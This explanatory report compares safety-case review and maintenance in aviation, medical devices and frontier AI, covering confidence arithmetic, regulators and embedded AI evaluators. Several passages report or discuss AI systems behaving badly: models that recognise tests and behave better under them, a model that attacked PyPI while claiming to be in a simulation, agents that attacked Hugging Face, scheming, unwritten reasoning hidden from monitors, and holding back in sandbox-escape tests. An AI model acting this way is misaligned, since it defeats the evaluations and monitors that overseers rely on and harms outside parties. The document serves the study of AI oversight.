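Another technique accepted an argument about 21 hazards even though the evidence for one of them was very poor, because good evidence about the others outweighed it. When Graydon and Holloway relabelled 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what was known about it, the technique rejected the argument.

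They concluded that nobody had shown any of these techniques to be trustworthy enough for deciding whether to put a critical system into service. Many practitioners are also sceptical. Barrett and colleagues report that 13 of the 19 practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed had a negative view of numerical methods, and only one had a positive view.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their new method avoids these problems. They multiply by confidence in the hazard list, so very low confidence in the list brings the result close to zero. They also check the logic first, which should expose a badly supported claim before anyone calculates an average that hides it.

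These are good answers to both examples, but one of Bloomfield and Rushby's own calculations also gives a strange result. Testing makes them 95% confident that a program contains no unreachable code, and automated analysis makes them 90% confident. If the two checks are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. They multiply this by 90%, their confidence that the checks are independent and sufficient, and get 89.5%. Adding the second check has left them less confident than the 95% they had from testing alone, even though they would still have the test results if the checks turned out to overlap.

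Stating confidence in words instead of numbers has problems too. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. But before the *Challenger* disaster, managers trusted numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious worries about the shuttle's seals in cold weather. A confidence figure is a poor pass mark, and it is probably safest to use it to compare two versions of an argument or find the claim that most needs work.

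### Trying the method on frontier AI

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a published template for arguing that an AI system lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. Nobody can test for kinds of attack that do not exist yet, so the template relies on the developer noticing new ones and responding. Barrett and colleagues filled in part of this argument with invented details. Their claim was that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days, which requires three things:

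- Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
- Staff revise the safety case within five more days.
- The company takes the system offline within one day of learning that the safety case no longer holds.

Each of these has an item of evidence and a condition for relying on it. The seventh element is the condition that there are no delays between the steps. To be 95% confident in the seven-day claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every element. Multiplying illustrative confidence figures of between 60% and 90% for the elements gave 17% confidence in the claim, and adding up the doubts instead gave zero. A full safety case would have many more elements.

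Bloomfield and Rushby re-examined this example and found that the formula's multiplication is correct here, because each step depends on the success of the one before. A developer that wants more confidence therefore needs better evidence or a better design.

Barrett and colleagues' defeaters show where to start. Attackers have sometimes gone unnoticed for weeks, and a company's leaders might ignore the shutdown procedure under pressure to keep the system running. An independent authority over shutdowns would help counter that pressure. Anthropic's delay in noticing its 2026 incidents shows that slow detection is a real problem.

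Barrett and colleagues estimated how likely such doubts were to be right by having 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play experts in different fields and revise their forecasts over several rounds. The panel gave a 67% chance that developers' incentives would discourage shutdowns, and a 19% chance that models would scheme to get around their training. The answers varied little when the researchers repeated this, but 50 copies of one model can all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The panel had done well on 100 ordinary forecasting questions, but those had outcomes people could check.

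The study also found a problem that better forecasts would not solve. If monitoring might miss some new attacks, Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to assess the risk from those it misses, which would mean estimating the harm from attacks that nobody has imagined. Barrett and colleagues concluded that a detailed shared understanding between developers and regulators may be a more realistic goal than a confidence figure that everyone trusts.

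### When a model recognises the test

One of the seven elements in that study is that a shutdown drill must be representative of a real emergency. Staff in a drill know that it will cost the company little, so a prompt response is weaker evidence of what they would do when millions of paying customers depended on the system. The same problem arises when a model recognises that it is being tested.

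Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but an AI model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it.

The 3/*n* rule works only if the trials are representative of real use. Suppose a developer runs 30,000 tests of whether a model tries to get round its restrictions, and it never does. This appears to support an upper limit of one in 10,000 on how often it would try. But if the model recognised 90% of the tests as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless, only the other 3,000 are informative, and the limit is one in 1,000. If it recognised all of them, the results set no limit on how often it misbehaves in real use, and running ten times as many tests of the same kind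 would not help.

If a model behaves better in tests it recognises, its average rate of misbehaviour can understate the rate in real use, even when some tests detect the misbehaviour. Suppose it misbehaves in two of 1,000 tests that it does not recognise, and in none of 9,000 that it does. The overall rate is 0.02%, but the rate in real use could be closer to 0.2%.

Developers cannot easily tell which tests a model recognised as tests. A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it seems to be in a test, but it may also recognise one without mentioning it. Realistic tests are also hardest to build for the most serious harms. Testers can copy everyday programming tasks from real work, but they have to invent a situation in which the model could sabotage a power station, and an invented situation is more likely to contain clues that it is a test.

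Tests can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is in real use, so developers cannot correct the error with a fixed safety margin. Some OpenAI models respected warnings more often in real use than in tests, and Mythos 5 attacked PyPI while writing that it was in a simulation, so suspecting a test may sometimes make a model behave worse.

In Assurance 2.0, the possibility that a model behaves differently in tests than in real use is an undercutting defeater. The developer could try to refute it by comparing the model's behaviour on similar tasks in both settings. That works for common tasks, but real opportunities to cause a catastrophe are hopefully too rare to provide a sample.

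If a developer can't rule out that a model recognised its safety tests and held back, the developer has to weaken the safety claim or rest more of the argument on safeguards such as a sandbox, which should work whatever the model intends. But part of the evidence for a sandbox comes from asking models to break out of it, and a model could recognise that test and hold back too.

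## How safety documents are reviewed

Authors can miss faults in their own safety arguments even after a careful search, so most industries have someone else check them. Reviews differ in who reads the documents, what else the reviewers can see, what standard they apply and what happens when they object. A reviewer who can refuse a certificate has much more influence than one who can only write a critical report.

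### Aircraft software: four stages of involvement

FAA reviewers, or people acting for the FAA, usually examine a DO-178C project at four points, called stages of involvement. The table shows how they apply to the imaginary brake software.

| Stage | When it happens | What the reviewer asks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning | Before most of the development work | Would these plans meet the objectives if everyone followed them? | Does the plan treat the brake software as Level A, and who will check the engineers' work? |
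| 2. Development | When at least half of the requirements, design and code exist | Are the engineers following the plans? | Can the reviewer get from requirement S-12 to the number 300 in the code, and back? |
| 3. Verification | When at least half of the tests and results exist | Do the tests cover the requirements, and can the company explain any gaps? | Why does no test release the pedal after the aircraft has settled? |
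| 4. Final review | When the company considers the work complete | Has the company met every objective, and are the remaining problems acceptable? | Do the open problem reports include anything that could affect braking? |

The early stages save money because a company can respond to an objection at stage 1 by rewriting a plan, while the same objection at stage 4 could mean repeating years of tests. The FAA considers the software level, the company's experience and anything unusual in the design when deciding how closely to follow each project.

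Reviewers separate findings from observations. A finding means the company has not shown that it meets an objective, and the company must fix the problem before approval. An observation is a suggestion for improvement, which the company may decline. If the FAA and the company disagree about what the rules require, the FAA can set out its position in a formal issue paper, and the company replies in writing.

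Reviewers check only a sample of the records. Suppose the brake project has 10,000 trace links and the reviewer checks 50 at random. If 5% of the links are wrong, the reviewer has a 92% chance of finding at least one. If only ten links are wrong, the chance is about 5%. Sampling can therefore show whether a company works carelessly, but it is likely to miss a single dangerous mistake.

The FAA doesn't have enough specialists to review every document itself, so it delegates much of the work to individual engineers, some of them consultants and some company employees. They check documents and can approve some of them on the FAA's behalf. Large manufacturers can have a unit of such employees, under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization. These employees know the product much better than a visiting official does, and can object to a design while it is still easy to change.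 But they have a conflict of interest, because they are reviewing their own employer's work.

The Boeing 737 MAX showed how delegated review can fail. After the crashes of 2018 and 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had known too little about the plane's new flight-control function to judge Boeing's assessment of it independently. The panel also reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who were acting for the FAA. In 2020, Congress made it illegal for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with employees doing this work. The FAA still delegates because it would otherwise need to hire thousands of engineers, many of them from the same companies.

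### Medical devices: the FDA and notified bodies

An FDA reviewer works mainly from what the maker submits. For a 510(k) submission, a lead reviewer consults specialists in areas such as software and clinical use, and compares the new device with one already on sale. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time the maker takes to answer a formal request for more information. The maker normally has up to 180 days to reply, and if the maker misses the deadline, the FDA treats the submission as withdrawn.

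The FDA expects its reviewers to explain each objection. For the infusion pump described earlier, a reviewer might object that the maker tested the keypad only with a machine and ask for a test with nurses. The maker can run the test, send other evidence or argue that the request is unnecessary. If the reviewer still refuses clearance, the maker can appeal to more senior FDA staff.

FDA reviewers see little of the company itself. The FDA doesn't normally inspect the factory before clearing a 510(k) device, though it usually does before approving the riskiest kinds of device. Reviewers can ask why a test is missing, but they may never meet the engineer at the company who thought it should have been run.

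In Europe, the maker of a medium- or high-risk device usually chooses and pays a notified body, which audits the company's quality system, reviews technical files and decides whether to issue a certificate. The notified body examines the file for every device in the highest-risk class, but only a sample of the files for many lower-risk devices. A maker may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment and must disclose earlier refusals, which makes it harder to find a lenient one. National authorities appoint and supervise notified bodies.

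Document reviews can miss fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. The auditors announced their visits, and the company hid the evidence before they came. French government inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010. European rules now require some unannounced audits.

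### Nimrod: a safety case that passed review

The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft that burned over Afghanistan in 2006 passed without anyone needing to hide anything from a regulator. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) identified the safety case's author as the manufacturer, BAE Systems, its customer as the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, and its independent adviser as the defence technology company QinetiQ.

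The Nimrod safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to excerpts from the inquiry's report in the London Review of Books. Haddon-Cave called it "riddled with errors" and found that it had missed the key dangers. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it looked, because for part of that time the aircraft had been newer and had carried different equipment.

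According to the inquiry's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left unresolved. The project team gave the job to a relatively junior person and did not supervise them enough. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading BAE Systems' reports.

The safety case was supposed to be finished, but many of its risks were still open. A careful reader could have seen the contradiction by comparing the hazard log with the conclusion, without knowing much about fuel pipes. QinetiQ's independence did not help because nobody there used it to object.

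Haddon-Cave recommended stronger leadership, clearer personal responsibility and a military airworthiness regulator independent of the teams that buy and operate aircraft. He wanted safety cases to be short, easy to understand and written largely by the people who worked with the aircraft. The Ministry of Defence created the regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), in April 2010. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle, according to the regulator's slides (UK MAA, 2014). The four it rejected included a new name for safety cases and a professional body for safety experts.

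### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

In 2011, Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25, argued that the format encourages this kind of failure. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports them and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She thought engineers should instead try to show how the system could be unsafe. The Nimrod safety case fits her description well, since its writers began with the belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" and found what they expected.

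Supporters of safety cases reply that anyone who writes a safety document has a reason to make the product look good, including a company that follows a prescriptive standard. They add that a safety case at least shows the reasoning, so critics can challenge it. The writer can also list defeaters (possible reasons the argument is wrong), and the company can assign someone to argue the other side, as OpenAI does with its dissent reports.

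These replies give good reasons for changing how people write and review safety cases, but they mostly concede Leveson's point about human nature. A similar problem affects reviewers, who tend to check the hazards a well-organised argument covers and may not think about the ones it leaves out. One remedy is for the reviewer to list the main hazards before opening the safety case, and then compare that list with the hazards the case covers.

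There is little evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer. Neither the fall in British offshore accidents nor the FDA's infusion-pump pilot settles the question. In a better test, researchers would give similar teams the same design with known faults, have only half the teams write safety cases, and count the faults each team found. This would still leave out much of what matters in a real company, such as whether managers pay to fix the faults.

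In *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) interviewed nine people from the car, railway, medical-device and aviation industries, including two assessors from an American federal agency. Seven said that the structure of an assurance case helped developers and assessors communicate. One assessor said it let the agency describe problems with a submission more precisely. A safety analyst said that writing the argument down forced people to ask whether they had evidence for their assumptions.

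The complaint they rated most important was that large safety cases are hard to navigate and understand, especially as diagrams. They also said that the argument was difficult to keep up to date and that few people had the skill to write a good one. Some thought the format gave manufacturers too much freedom to leave out awkward aspects of safety, a concern similar to Leveson's. Seven of the nine recommended starting early, and seven recommended involving more people in the analysis, including outside reviewers.

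The researchers invited 45 people, mostly personal contacts and attendees of software safety events. Those who agreed to talk may have been unusually interested in safety cases. Their answers are decent evidence that safety cases help people communicate, but they do not show that the resulting products are safer.

### Two reviews of Anthropic's pilot report

AI developers have no regulator who must approve a safety argument before release, so Anthropic arranged its own reviews. In October 2025, it published a trial report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage Anthropic or other organisations. The report concluded that this risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team and METR, an outside organisation, reviewed the report.

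METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that METR read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and samples of test data, and interviewed key employees. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its verdict would depend on and asked the company to confirm them. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. This procedure can uncover mistakes and omissions, but it relies on Anthropic to answer honestly.

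METR then checked whether the reasoning supported each main claim, whether Anthropic had provided enough information, and whether METR agreed with the claim. It graded its objections as minor, significant or critical. It had no critical objections, meaning ones likely to change the report's main conclusion.

| Claim in the report | METR's verdict | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| The risk from Opus 4 is very low | Agreed | Some gaps in reasoning and information |
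| Each of nine pathways to catastrophe adds little risk | Agreed on all nine | Gaps in information on two |
| Opus 4 is unreliable at long, complex tasks | Agreed | Only minor objections |
| It cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Mostly agreed | The claim does not say how complex |
| It is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Mostly agreed | Some reasoning may be too confident |

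METR's biggest doubt was about "instinctual" misaligned reasoning. Opus 4 wrote out its thinking on hard tasks, so Anthropic could look there for signs of bad intentions. But a model may not need to write anything down to recognise a test or favour a harmful goal. METR thought Opus 4 could be doing a good deal of this unwritten reasoning without the tests revealing it, but considered this unlikely, based on earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

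A reviewer can accept a conclusion while rejecting some of the evidence for it. Anthropic had cited how easily Opus 4 could be tricked into breaking its rules as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. In a smaller objection, METR replied that this was barely evidence, because a capable model can also be easy to trick.

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic marked each cut in the text and gave general reasons for the cuts, such as preventing misuse and protecting commercial secrets. METR confirmed that the marks were accurate and judged the cuts reasonable. It recommended summarising one set of removed details, about how much more computing power had gone into the new model, and Anthropic added a short explanation.

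The reviews led to changes in both the report and the company. A draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, say that both reviews endorsed the estimated level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. The reviews also led Anthropic to substantially revise its account of the threats. Some disagreements remained, though Bowman and colleagues thought more time might have resolved them.

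The most useful discovery was that Anthropic's training had probably discouraged its models from revealing harmful information in their written reasoning, as Anthropic (2025) acknowledged in the report. This makes clean-looking reasoning less reassuring. People inside the company had misunderstood each other about the training, and those writing the report did not know about this weakness in their evidence until METR asked. Anthropic reduced this kind of training pressure in its next models.

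This was an easy test of the procedure, though. Opus 4 was not capable enough for Anthropic's policy to require such a report, so an unfavourable verdict would not have delayed a product. In the roughly ten weeks between the main draft and publication, Anthropic released two models that the report did not cover. A reviewer would face much more pressure if they objected to a valuable new model when a competitor was about to release one.

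METR (2026) examined two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, from 11 February and 3 March, and published a review of each with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see which objections led to changes. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies could check the release of confidential facts but could not veto the report.

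### Reviewers inside the company

A reviewer who reads a finished report relies on the company to know what to include. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with "employee-like" access, but the access they have provided differs considerably.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*,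 a French news report, Anthropic says it will generally try to share design details, after internal approval, when they really matter to an assessment.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, is on the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

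OpenAI announced its programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The programme divided the work among four organisations, each with a defined task.

| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Restrictions on using what employees say |
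| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later the monitors | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | No publishing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes more of the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

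The rule on employees is more restrictive. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule helps prevent Apollo from publishing a rumour or a mistake, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish what employees say.

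Assessors may have limited access to what a company's employees say. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessor Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

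The Nimrod's engineers and crews took no part in its safety case, although they were the people most likely to know where the aircraft leaked. An engineer at OpenAI who has noticed a similar problem might not tell a reviewer if the company has to know about the conversation first. An approved list of interviewees is therefore a more serious limit than it may seem, even if OpenAI grants most requests.

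Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most detailed terms, and states that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". Transluce's staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documentation. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

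The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter more than any redaction, because several of the worst sabotage risks arise before a model is released. If Transluce found that the tests missed deception in an internal-only model, the committee would learn of it but the public might not.

Mowshowitz, who blogs at thezvi, thinks the four assessors are good choices and their investigations are valuable, but that the programme falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. His assessment seems right. Four narrow investigations can find serious problems, and Apollo's four questions are close to claims in a safety case, but an assessor with a fixed task is less likely to find a problem nobody thought to ask about.

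### Assurance Levels for AI audits

Readers of these reviews need to know how much each reviewer took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show this. The levels depend on how much the auditors could check for themselves, whereas aviation's levels depend on how much harm a failure could do.

| Level | What the audit can support | Status in January 2026 |
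|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Conclusions about risks across the company, with more confidential evidence and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Broader conclusions with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
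| AAL-4 | Confidence that the company has not deceived the auditors in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

A company might say that it has no model more capable than the one the auditors tested. At AAL-1, the auditors might have to accept this. At AAL-2, they could interview staff and look at records of how the company uses its computing power. AAL-4 would require them to be sure that nobody had falsified those records, so they would need a way to verify what the chips had been doing. Researchers are still working out how to do that.

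On this scale, OpenAI's narrower pilots look closest to AAL-1, though some of their access goes beyond that level. METR's work at Anthropic seems nearer to AAL-2 because it covers the company's practices and incidents as well as its models. Neither could rule out a determined attempt to deceive the auditors. Giving each audit a level would at least make these limits clear to politicians and customers who might otherwise assume that all independent audits are equally thorough.

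Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole organisation, including models it never releases, and want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. The proposals are sensible, but the paper's co-authors include employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could benefit if such audits became standard.

### How independent the reviewers are

All three fields let companies influence who reviews them, but in different ways.

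| | Aircraft software in the US | Devices in the US | Devices in Europe | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | FAA staff and delegates, including company employees | Mainly FDA staff | A notified body | Outside evaluators |
| Who chooses the reviewer | The FAA, although companies propose delegates | The FDA | The maker | The developer |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, and companies for their delegates | Taxpayers and industry fees | The maker | It varies, and Transluce accepts no fee |
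| Who can block the product | The FAA | The FDA | The notified body | The developer |

Of the three kinds of reviewer, an FDA reviewer is formally the most independent, because a company cannot choose a different agency and the fee it pays does not depend on the result. A notified body is less independent because it could lose a customer, but a government oversees it and it can refuse a certificate. An FAA delegate may work for the manufacturer but acts under the FAA's authority.

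No such authority backs embedded AI evaluators. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot be a real check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any powers it grants METR. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Accountants with comparable ties to a client would probably have to recuse themselves.

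Gyges wrote this criticism a month before Anthropic announced its terms, which address part of it by ruling out a veto on METR's findings. METR's work on the pilot report also shows that a reviewer with social ties to a company can still find things that embarrass it. But the ties still matter, because outsiders can't tell what such a reviewer decided not to pursue.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial relationships, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work on standard terms so that companies could not seek out a lenient auditor. A nonprofit with government-approved standards would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. European governments supervise notified bodies in a similar way. This supervision would make the auditors' verdicts more trustworthy, but it would not oblige developers to act on them. Even in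 the audits that Illinois requires, auditors will not decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

One advantage AI evaluators have over aviation and medical-device reviewers is that they can publish more of their objections. METR can tell the public that it disagrees with Anthropic, and why, while the FAA publishes little of what its reviewers find in a company's software records, and notified bodies keep most of their objections confidential. But if METR thinks a new model is too dangerous, it can only say so and hope that the company's board, its customers or a government will act.

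## Keeping safety documents current

A favourable review applies to a product as it was when the reviewer examined it. The safety document can become false later even if nobody edits it. The safety case for the program that flags collapsed lungs stops being true if the maker retrains the program, if doctors start using it on children, or if the hospital buys scanners whose images look different from those in the tests. New scanners are the easiest of these changes to miss, because the program and its use look the same.

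A document can even be out of date on the day of its approval, if engineers changed the design after someone had assessed it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tend to lift the nose. Boeing added a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail. On 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, a sensor wrongly indicated that a plane's nose was too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in all.

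MCAS began as a modest function for steep, fast turns. Boeing made it much more powerful in March 2016, after test flights revealed a handling problem at low speed too.

| | Early design | After March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| When it could act | In fast flight | In slow flight as well |
| What triggered it | A high nose angle and strong g-forces | A high nose angle alone |
| Largest single movement of the stabiliser | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
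| Boeing's rating of an unintended activation in normal flight | Major | Major |

The new MCAS design could move the stabiliser about four times as far as the old one, and one faulty sensor was now enough to trigger it. If the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds after the pilot had corrected the movement, MCAS acted again. But Boeing kept the hazard rating at "major". A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

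The rating was based on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other warnings that a faulty sensor sets off, such as a shaking control column. According to a 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transportation committee, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic.

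Regulators knew even less about the change. The international panel that reviewed the plane's certification found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard assessments as MCAS changed. It also found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that did not talk to each other. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the more powerful version, but key certification engineers said they did not. The staff responsible for pilot training did not know about it either, and the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

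If the safety documents had linked the "major" rating to the 0.6-degree figure, engineers would have known to review the rating when the figure changed. A review might not have changed the rating, because Boeing did reconsider the hazard and came to the same conclusion. Indonesia's accident investigators found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots followed industry guidance and were still wrong. But up-to-date documents would have given outsiders a chance to object. The international panel thought FAA engineers would probably have raised a formal issue paper about MCAS if they had understood it.

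### Change control in DO-178C

Under DO-178C, engineers who want to change released software start with a problem report or a change request. They then do a change impact analysis to determine what they must redo.

Suppose the maker of the imaginary brake software adds a routine that logs brake temperatures. The trace data don't link the routine to braking, because no braking requirement mentions temperature. But FAA guidance also calls for checks on timing, memory, shared data and the separation between programs. If the brake routine needs up to 8 milliseconds of every 10-millisecond cycle and the new routine takes 3, the two can need 11 milliseconds, which is more than the cycle allows. The company has to fix the overrun and repeat the timing tests for the brakes, even though nobody has edited the braking code.

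If the configuration index shows that 38 of 40 files are unchanged, the company may be able to reuse the test results for those files, but only where the impact analysis shows that the other two do not affect them.

Engineers also have to recheck the open problem reports, the list of known faults the company has decided not to fix yet. FAA and EASA guidance separates faults that could affect safety from those that affect only a minor function, the development process or the paperwork. A fault can move from one group to another when the software around it changes. An occasional wrong temperature does no harm in a maintenance log, but it could be dangerous if a later release used the temperature to decide when to reduce braking.

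These checks would not have exposed the mistake with MCAS. They can confirm that the code and tests match a new limit of 2.5 degrees, but the aircraft's safety engineers have to decide whether that limit is safe.

### Maintenance under IEC 62304

The introduction to IEC 62304 states that many incidents with medical devices involve service or maintenance, including inappropriate software updates, and that maintenance is as important as development. The maker needs a maintenance plan that explains how it will collect complaints and other feedback after release and decide which are problems.

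Suppose hospitals report that the infusion pump described earlier is again registering some key presses twice. The maker opens a problem report, investigates the cause and assesses whether the fault could hurt a patient. It finds that six of the seven reports come from one hospital, which has switched to a stronger disinfectant. The liquid seeps under the keys and makes their contacts bounce for up to 90 milliseconds, but the software waits only 70. The pump has not changed, but the test on worn keypads no longer represents the keypads in that hospital.

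The maker then has to decide whether to change the software, and record the reason if it doesn't. The standard requires the maker to check how the change affects the existing risk controls, because a longer delay might make the pump miss quick presses. The maker repeats the relevant tests, gives the release a new version number, and informs users and regulators where the law requires it. It also has to analyse problem reports for trends, which is how it would notice that six came from the same place.

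IEC 62304 is better suited than DO-178C to catching this kind of change because it requires the manufacturer to monitor experience with the product after release. Aviation also requires such monitoring, but under separate rules for keeping aircraft airworthy. Neither approach helps if nurses correct the extra digit without reporting it.

### Approving changes in advance

A maker that retrains a learned component every few months could spend much of its time waiting for approval. The FDA therefore allows a predetermined change control plan, which the maker submits with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make the changes it describes without a new submission for each. The current guidance dates from August 2025, and Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain what the plan's three parts must contain:

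- The **description of modifications** lists specific changes that the maker can verify, and states whether they happen automatically and whether they apply to every device or only to some.
- The **modification protocol** explains how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with the pass marks for the tests and the conditions for going back to the old version.
- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

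One of the FDA's examples is a patient monitor whose maker retrains it to raise fewer false alarms. Suppose the plan requires false alarms to fall by at least 20%. The monitor must still detect at least 95% of 400 recorded emergencies, and at least 90% of the 40 that involve patients with pacemakers. The retrained model raises 30% fewer false alarms and detects 384 emergencies, or 96%. But it detects only 31 of the 40 in patients with pacemakers, or about 78%, so the maker may not release it under the plan.

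The maker adds more recordings from patients with pacemakers and tries again. This time, the model detects 37 of the 40 and passes. The maker releases it, tells users what has changed and watches how it performs in hospitals.

Repeated attempts weaken the test, though. If an unsuitable model has a 10% chance of passing by luck, at least one of five such models will pass about 41% of the time. Brown and Szewczyk mention that the FDA expects makers to keep test data separate from training data. A careful plan would also limit how often the maker uses the same test set.

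The plan would not cover a new claim that the monitor can predict an emergency. Under its own plan, the maker of a tool for checking skin lesions could extend it to more smartphones with good enough cameras, but adding heat-sensing images or offering the tool directly to patients would fall outside the plan. The device's intended use must stay the same, and most changes to the plan itself need a new submission. A maker that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally.

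This approach works because the maker can say in advance what will change and how to test it. A frontier model developer often cannot do this, because a new model may have abilities nobody planned. The developer can at least specify which discoveries would invalidate its safety argument.

### Dynamic safety cases

In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, which use data from the system in use to keep the safety argument current. Carmen Cârlan and colleagues adapted the idea to frontier models in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They attach measurable indicators to the safety case's claims, a practice they take from UL 4600, the standard for self-driving vehicles. When an indicator crosses its threshold, software marks the claim and every claim that depends on it as doubtful, and people decide what to do.

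The table shows how a developer might do this for three claims.

| Claim | Indicator | When to reopen the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Filters check every conversation for help with bioweapons | Conversations checked, as a share of all conversations | Below 100% |
| Models under test cannot reach the internet | Connections from test computers to outside addresses | Any connection |
| Monitors catch a model that secretly does a second task | The model's success rate in monthly trials | Above 5% |

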